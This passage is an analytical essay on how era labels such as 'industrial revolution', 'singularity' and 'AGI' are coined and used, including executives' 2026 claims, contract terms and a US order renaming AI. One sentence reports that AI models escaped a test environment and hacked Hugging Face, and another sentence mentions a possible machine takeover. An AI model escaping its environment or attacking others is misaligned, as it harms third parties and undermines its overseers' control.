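Opponents accepted that people had changed the planet, but many thought that 1952 was far too late, because farming, the colonisation of the Americas and the burning of coal had all left marks before then. These changes also reached different places at different times, which makes a single worldwide boundary misleading. Others objected to an epoch that had so far lasted about 70 years, when epochs normally last millions of years. Several preferred to call the Anthropocene an "event", a looser term that doesn't require an exact starting date. Geologists also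 use it for the slow rise of oxygen in the ancient atmosphere.

The union expects people to go on using the word informally, and they have. The vote was a demanding test of an era label. Supporters had to name a boundary, provide physical evidence for it and persuade specialists, which nobody has had to do for the fourth industrial revolution.

### Whether to divide time at all

Some historians think the problem is how people draw the boundaries between eras. In *Must We Divide History into Periods?*, first published in French in 2014, the medievalist Jacques Le Goff argued that the Renaissance was one of several revivals within a long Middle Ages that lasted until the mid-eighteenth century, rather than a separate age. Farming, famine, monarchy and the power of the Church had continued across the supposed break. The sharp division owed much to nineteenth-century historians such as Jules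 Michelet and Jacob Burckhardt.

In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), David Edgerton objects to dating periods by inventions. He argues that most histories of technology record when something first appeared instead of when people used it most. Steam power was more important in 1900 than in 1800, both in absolute terms and relative to other sources of power. The German army that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 took more than 600,000 horses with it, though the war is remembered for tanks and rockets. Dating by use would also place the space age later than Sputnik's flight in 1957, since people have launched more satellites since 2019 than in all the years before.

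Edgerton's objection is especially strong against labels coined early. When a technology is invented, nobody knows how widely it will spread or how long older ones will last, so anyone who names an era after it is forecasting its use, often without noticing. But use is an imperfect guide to importance too. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet the weapons have affected what governments dare to do.

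The sociologist Mike Savage made a related complaint about his own field in *Against Epochalism* (2009), arguing that British sociologists have repeatedly claimed to be living through a fundamental break with the past. Writers of the 1990s announced a new kind of modernity, much as writers of the 1960s had announced the end of traditional society. Comparing detailed evidence about the present with a simple picture of the past makes it easy to find a break, so a researcher who wants to show that one happened needs comparable evidence from before and after it.

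Le Goff nevertheless defended periods. Historians can't describe every year separately, and they need a way to say that many things changed together. Teachers need periods too. He objected to treating the divisions as natural facts, since people make them for a purpose and can revise them. His defence seems right, and it suggests a practical test. A period is useful if knowing that something belongs to it lets us infer things we would not otherwise have guessed. "Industrial" passes this test for Britain in 1880, because we can correctly infer large cities, railways and wage labour from it. A historian of childhood or religion might still need different dates.

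The defence works much better for past eras than for future ones, because a historian can check whether the changes occurred together, while someone naming a coming age has to assume they will.

### Which labels could have been wrong

None of these names was a testable forecast by itself, except perhaps "space age" in 1946, which implied only that people would reach space. The testable forecasts come from statements that particular people attached to the names.

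| Label | When people named it | Most testable forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution | Standard about a century after the start | None | – |
| Atomic age | Within weeks | Electricity too cheap to meter; 1,000 US reactors by 2000 | Both wrong |
| Space age | 11 years before Sputnik | People on Mars in the 1980s, if funded | Not funded, did not happen |
| Post-industrial society | After the shift to services had begun | Society dominated by services and universities by 2003–2023 | Right on services, mostly wrong on universities |
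| Anthropocene | Decades or more after any proposed start | None; a claim about existing sediment | Geologists rejected the formal epoch |
| Fourth industrial revolution | At its supposed start | Tipping points by 2025 | Many clear misses |
| Singularity | Before the event | Superhuman intelligence by 1978, 2000, 2021 or 2030 | First three wrong, last open |

This is a small sample of labels that people still remember, and someone looking for successes might choose "the computer age" instead. Still, Bell's forecast about services, the clearest success in the table, followed a trend he could already measure. Most of the others required a new technology to spread through society quickly, which forecasters have often misjudged even when the technology worked.

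The success of "industrial revolution" may make new labels sound more credible than they are. When Toynbee used the term, his readers could look back on a century of factories, but people who write about a coming "singularity" are asking for the same confidence before it has happened.

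## What era labels do in public and expert debate

Since 2025, the heads of several large technology companies have announced that the singularity, artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence has already arrived. These labels rarely contain a forecast that could be proved wrong, but people use them for many other purposes, such as attracting investors or warning governments. The US government has ordered its agencies to adopt one of them.

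### How the singularity moved to the present

Vinge used "singularity" for a point beyond which prediction fails, and Kurzweil used it for a period beginning in 2045. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, placed it in the present in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), writing that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. Someone falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing unusual while crossing the horizon, so under this metaphor the singularity can have begun even though daily life looks the same.

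Altman also wrote that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is true because an exponential curve multiplies by the same factor every decade. The curve therefore has no special point at which a singularity could begin, and someone watching computers improve in 1990 could also have announced one. Altman went on to predict, among other things, systems with new insights in 2026 and perhaps useful robots in 2027. By giving a timetable for the years after the singularity starts, he implied that prediction still works then.

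Other executives made similar announcements in 2026:

| Speaker | Statement | Meaning the speaker gave |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, January | "We have entered the technological singularity" | A point of no return, as AI accelerates past human intelligence |
| Demis Hassabis, May | "We're at the foothills of the singularity" | "The era that we're in" |
| Sam Altman, July | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | The moment he and his colleagues used to talk about at lunch |
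| Jensen Huang, September | "AGI has arrived" | None |
| Elon Musk, November | "Welcome to the singularity" | None |

LaPresse (2026) reported Musk's January statement. At the end of that month, he called a new social network for AI agents "the very early stages of the singularity", and in July he wrote that "we are in the Singularity".

When a speaker gives no clear definition, reporters have to supply one. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took Altman to mean that AI can now improve itself. *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) defined the singularity as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and control. These claims differ because a program could improve its own code and still be worse than people at most things.

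### A summary and a warning

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, used the phrase to close Google's annual developer conference, after the company had spent two hours presenting new models, AI agents, a search box and smart glasses. He told Semafor that he and his colleagues had debated the line "back and forth", and that he wanted to be authentic about his thinking on AGI. He pointed to agents, programming, and parts of science and mathematics as signs of a beginning. A single word for all these changes is convenient, as Le Goff thought historical periods were.

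However, a summary like this suggests that everything it covers is advancing together. Musk's November post was about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Someone told only that we are in the singularity couldn't have inferred either of these facts.

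Hassabis also wanted people to prepare. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said this was partly why he had used "a little bit provocative" terms. He hoped for more urgency from governments, economists and the public, and described the coming year of AI agents as "a practice run" for AGI. This is unusually direct evidence of why someone chose a label, but it doesn't show that the label worked. In the same interview, Hassabis complained that his economist friends still weren't taking AGI seriously enough.

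The word can also be used to calm people. The newsletter Faster, Please!, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, read Altman's title as an attempt to persuade readers that superintelligence would be a big but manageable, even mundane, change. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts but objected that he was trying to convince people all would be fine when the default outcome was clearly the opposite.

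### Money and talent

Musk's January announcement came as his company xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, and his post credited OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and promised 400,000 more Nvidia processors. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. The head of Crusoe had called the town "the birthplace of AGI", a label that may make the site more attractive to lenders than an ordinary data centre.

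Sociologists of technology have a theory of how such promises take effect. Harro van Lente set it out in *Promising Technology* (1993), a study of expectations in technical development. It works roughly like this:

1. Researchers or companies promise that a technology will do something valuable, often under a broad name.
2. Funders and rivals see an opportunity that they can't afford to miss.
3. They turn the promise into budgets, targets and jobs.
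4. Researchers now have to meet the targets, because missing them means falling behind.

Promises about a technology can become requirements. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) reviewed research on expectations in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* and argued that expectations help produce the future they describe by guiding work, justifying it and attracting investment. A name can be part of this process. In *The Rise of Membrane Technology*, Van Lente and Rip (1998) traced how "membrane technology" went from a term that only grouped separate lines of research to a field with its own programmes and specialists.

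Something similar may be happening with self-improving AI. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that the company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Lilian Weng left an AI company she had co-founded to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. Jeff Dean and other leading Google researchers left to start Discovery Loop, which plans to use automated research to improve its own AI first. But investors may be responding to what the models can already do. If so, they would have funded the same work under a less dramatic name.

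In 1982 Japan launched its Fifth Generation computer project, whose name implied that machines able to reason and converse were the next stage in the history of computing. Britain and the United States responded with large programmes of their own, although nobody had built such a machine. The Japanese project ended in the 1990s without producing one. The theory explains why people put effort into a promised technology, but it can't predict whether the technology will work.

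Financial markets are a counterexample. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after Huang's post declaring that AGI had arrived. They had fallen 0.3% when he made a similar claim in March. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. One day's prices can't separate the effect of Huang's post from that of Astra, which OpenAI had released days earlier.

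The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are a better indicator. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies want to borrow more to invest, which pushes rates up. By Halperin's rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of growth should add about one point to real rates. A survey he helped to run found that most people expect AI to add half a point to growth, which would raise rates by only the same amount. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of this to spending on AI, but he considers it far from a singularity.

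Halperin also cited work by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point, on average, around major model releases. Halperin suggested that the models had disappointed the market. Yields could also have fallen because alarmed investors bought Treasury bonds. In either case, there is little sign that investors as a whole expect what the executives announce.

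### Authority and inevitability

Anyone who announces that an era has begun is claiming to know which changes matter most. Huang's post had 10 million views by the next morning, far more than most technical evaluations get. Yet OpenAI's official posts about Astra didn't use the term AGI, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company had reached it but left readers to decide. ARC Prize, the organisation behind one of the tests on which Astra did best, said it was not claiming AGI.

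Borup and colleagues noted that people who work closest to a technology are often the most aware of its uncertainties. Huang and OpenAI's researchers fit this pattern. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution. Hassabis fits less well, because he is a scientist who runs a leading laboratory.

Outsiders have also quickly challenged such claims. Altman made his July statement days after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, asked the analyst Brian Jackson whether the incident supported Altman's claim. Jackson replied that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models had been trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI was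 able to shut them down. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) more bluntly compared many of Altman's statements to "hustles" or "pitches".

A label can also make a course of action seem inevitable. Saying that the world has crossed an event horizon, for example, implies that it is too late to decide whether to enter. Fisher and Severini worry about this kind of thinking in their argument about philosophies of history.

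But many people who accept that superintelligence is near want to slow or stop its development. Pachocki expects voluntary slowdowns to become common. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, urged leaders not to let society be handed over to AI. These people use the label for a danger they hope to avoid. Nobody has measured whether the label makes the wider public more resigned or more determined.

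### Arrivals that can't be late

Forecasters who say that something has already arrived no longer risk missing a date. According to Electrek (2026), Musk predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2025, then moved the date to 2026. Early in 2026 he declared that the world had entered the singularity. The AGI forecast could be proven wrong at the end of the year, but it is hard to say what evidence would disprove the claim about the singularity.

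"Foothills" is even harder to prove wrong. It doesn't specify how far away the summit is, so slow progress wouldn't contradict Hassabis. At an event described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that ten years from now people would realise they had been standing in the foothills. This forecasts how people will describe the present, and they might choose that description for reasons unrelated to AI's progress. He also said that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster. Scoring that claim would require a measure of impact, even though it sounds more precise.

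However, Hassabis and Altman both gave dates as well as using the label. Hassabis told Axios that he expected AGI around 2030 and saw 2029 as possible. Altman's forecast that systems would reach new insights in 2026 has come true, at least in mathematics. These forecasts can be scored whether or not anyone accepts the word "singularity".

### The uses of vagueness

Huang has used three labels in ways that seem to conflict:

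| Label | Huang's meaning | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "God AI" | A system that fully understands language, molecules, proteins and physics | Far beyond present technology |
| AGI, in March 2026 | AI that can build a company worth $1 billion, even briefly | Achieved |
| Superintelligence | AI that beats people at particular tasks | Already here |

In TechRadar's *'Don't be a doomer'*, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang complains that exaggerated fears have harmed the industry. His claim that AGI had been achieved relied on a definition suggested by the podcaster Lex Fridman. Mint's *Nvidia’s Huang says human-level AI has arrived. Don’t get too excited* reports how he qualified his answer: "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever". Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, reports that he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia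 at zero. The Vietnamese site Kiến Thức reports that he gave driving and protein analysis as examples of superintelligence.

These statements are consistent, since Huang means something different by each term. But they reverse the usual order, in which superintelligence is harder to reach than AGI. By Huang's definition, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997 was superintelligent. The definitions also suit a chip company, because they imply that customers can already buy the AI they want and that the AI people fear is far away.

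In *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984), Eric Eisenberg argued that people in organisations often benefit from being unclear. A vague goal lets people with different aims work together and lets leaders deny an interpretation later. Critics of AI companies have coined the word "glosslighting" for a sharper version of this, in which a speaker uses a term with a narrow technical definition, lets the audience assume its grander everyday meaning, and retreats to the narrow one if challenged.

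Eisenberg's argument also helps to defend vague labels, since engineers, investors and officials who disagree about AGI can still work on the same project. Researchers may be unable to define something precisely before anyone has built it, as MacIntyre's example of the wheel suggests. A vague statement doesn't prove an intention to mislead. It is reasonable to check whether speakers give a definition when asked and then keep to it. Hassabis explained his meaning within hours. Huang gave definitions in March and on 14 September, but none when he announced on 6 September that AGI had arrived.

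### Experiments on wording

If labels work as their users hope, changing a technology's name should change how people judge it. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) tested this in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* They described computer systems that make decisions, using different terms for different groups of participants. In the first study, with 397 people, the term affected how participants saw a system's properties, such as its complexity. In the second, with 622 people, it affected their evaluations, including how much they trusted the system.

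Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024) found that the word "AI" can also put people off. In one experiment, two groups read the same description of a television, except that one version included the term "artificial intelligence". The group that saw the term said they were less likely to buy it. The effect was stronger for products that seemed riskier.

A label's effect can also depend on people's politics, as a study of a different label shows. Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011) asked 2,267 Americans whether they thought the climate was changing. Among Republicans, 60% agreed when the question said "climate change" and 44% when it said "global warming". About 87% of Democrats agreed with either wording.

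These experiments show that wording affects answers given a moment later, but not that the effect lasts once people have used a product or heard an opponent's argument. None of them tested the word "singularity". Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same facts about AI, with and without the word, and asking both for the probabilities of specific events by specific dates. If the probabilities differed, the label would be changing what people expect as well as how they feel.

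### AGI as a contract term

For several years, the label "AGI" could determine who had rights to valuable technology. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its models. OpenAI's published terms excluded AGI from those rights and let the company's board determine when AGI had been reached. Its charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but "highly" and "most" are open to interpretation. The board could, in principle, have denied its largest investor rights to a system by deciding that the system met this definition.

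In December 2024, *The Information* reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate $100 billion in profits. This definition is easier to check, but it measures profit rather than ability. OpenAI might meet it with a popular chatbot that had no new abilities, but would not meet it with a superhuman machine that was too expensive to run at a profit.

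The companies changed the terms in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would last until 2032 even if AGI came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. In April 2026 they amended the deal again, so that the payments, now subject to a total cap, would continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress.

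The companies' terms therefore depended first on a label, then on a judge's decision, and finally on a date and a sum of money. When Huang said in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved, whether it had been still affected payments between the two companies, but this was no longer the case when he repeated the claim in September.

### Governments and their labels

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump had told the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". He had also polled his followers online, and 65% of the more than 50,000 who responded preferred "super intelligence" to "superior intelligence", according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs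 executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*.

Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* gives the full text of the order, which announces "a new era of Super Intelligence" but defines the term to cover exactly what US law already calls artificial intelligence. The law covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so in federal documents the new term includes ordinary spam filters.

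The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflects more advanced abilities. If Congress adopted a narrow definition, agencies would have no approved term for simpler systems such as spam filters.

Hindustan Times describes the order as an attempt to improve the technology's image when 71% of Americans in one poll wanted stricter limits on AI. A defender could argue that the old name undersells current systems. Guy Zidkia, the head of an AI company, told Giella that the new term reflects where the industry is already heading. The marketing professor Jean-Pierre Dubé expected confusion, because people in the field already use "superintelligence" for an intellect far beyond human ability in almost every domain. He thought the name would fail unless technology leaders adopted it.

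SpaceX now reports a "Super Intelligence" segment, which rents out computing capacity and runs the chatbot Grok. The segment earned $7.6 billion in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches ‘Financeable’ Chips*.

Giella found that federal agencies mostly comply but still mix the terms. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence", but half of the 12 listed projects had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would use "SI" only for a model at or near superintelligence. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy. The choice of term may therefore come to indicate a speaker's party more than any view about AI.

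According to Giella, the Trump administration has also used the label to name an institution it set up, the Super Intelligence Task Force, which is led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The name implies great power, but Trump has also used the word "super" to express concern. In December he said that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

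Chinese officials have used a related term, "intelligence explosion", for the runaway process Good described in 1965, as a warning. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that such an explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay probably makes it easier for other officials to raise the same worry, though it isn't a law.

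### "Normal technology" as a rival label

Some critics of these labels have offered one of their own. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They presented the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a recommendation for how to treat it. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word didn't imply that AI was unimportant. They expected AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, and argued that people could remain in control of it.

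Their label has uses too. It makes the history of earlier technologies seem relevant, and it supports policies that help society withstand accidents and misuse rather than attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. It may also reassure people who find talk of a singularity frightening or absurd.

The label "normal technology" can be as hard to refute as its rivals. If AI transformed the economy as much as electricity did, Narayanan and Kapoor could still call it normal, and Hassabis could say he had been right to call the earlier period the "foothills". The label also combines a description, a prediction and a recommendation, which makes it easy to accept all three on the evidence for one. Someone might agree that AI is a tool today but doubt that it will remain one.

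The phrase does exclude some futures, such as one in which a machine escapes human control and quickly takes over most economic activity. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with some of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if companies deployed it soon. They disagreed mainly about whether and when that would happen, which is a question about dates and abilities.

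### Measures in place of names

Several researchers have tried to replace the labels with a scale. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposed rating systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The scale rates narrow and general systems separately. What Huang calls superintelligence would be superhuman narrow AI, the rating Morris and colleagues gave the chess program Stockfish. They reserved "artificial superintelligence" for a system that outperforms everyone across a wide range of tasks.

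*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten equally weighted areas, such as reasoning, memory and mathematics. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. A total score shows progress better than a declaration that AGI has arrived, but it may hide a serious weakness. A system could score 90% without being able to form lasting memories, which would make it a poor replacement for most workers.

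Even a precise test leaves choices to the people who run it. ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on its test, 99.9% with OpenAI's own supporting software and 62.7% with the standard version. People debating whether AGI has arrived can quote whichever score supports their view.

Regulators need thresholds they can check before anyone knows what a model can do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Regulators can apply that rule without deciding whether the model is intelligent. But training computation is only a proxy for ability, and as algorithms improve, more highly capable models will fall below the threshold because they will need less computation to train.

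A bet forces people to agree on the wording of a prediction and decide how confident they are in it. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, bet on whether AI could do ten tasks. These include mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which a panel will still have to judge. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. On money alone, Brundage should accept those odds only if he thinks the chance of success is above about 91% (20,000/22,000).
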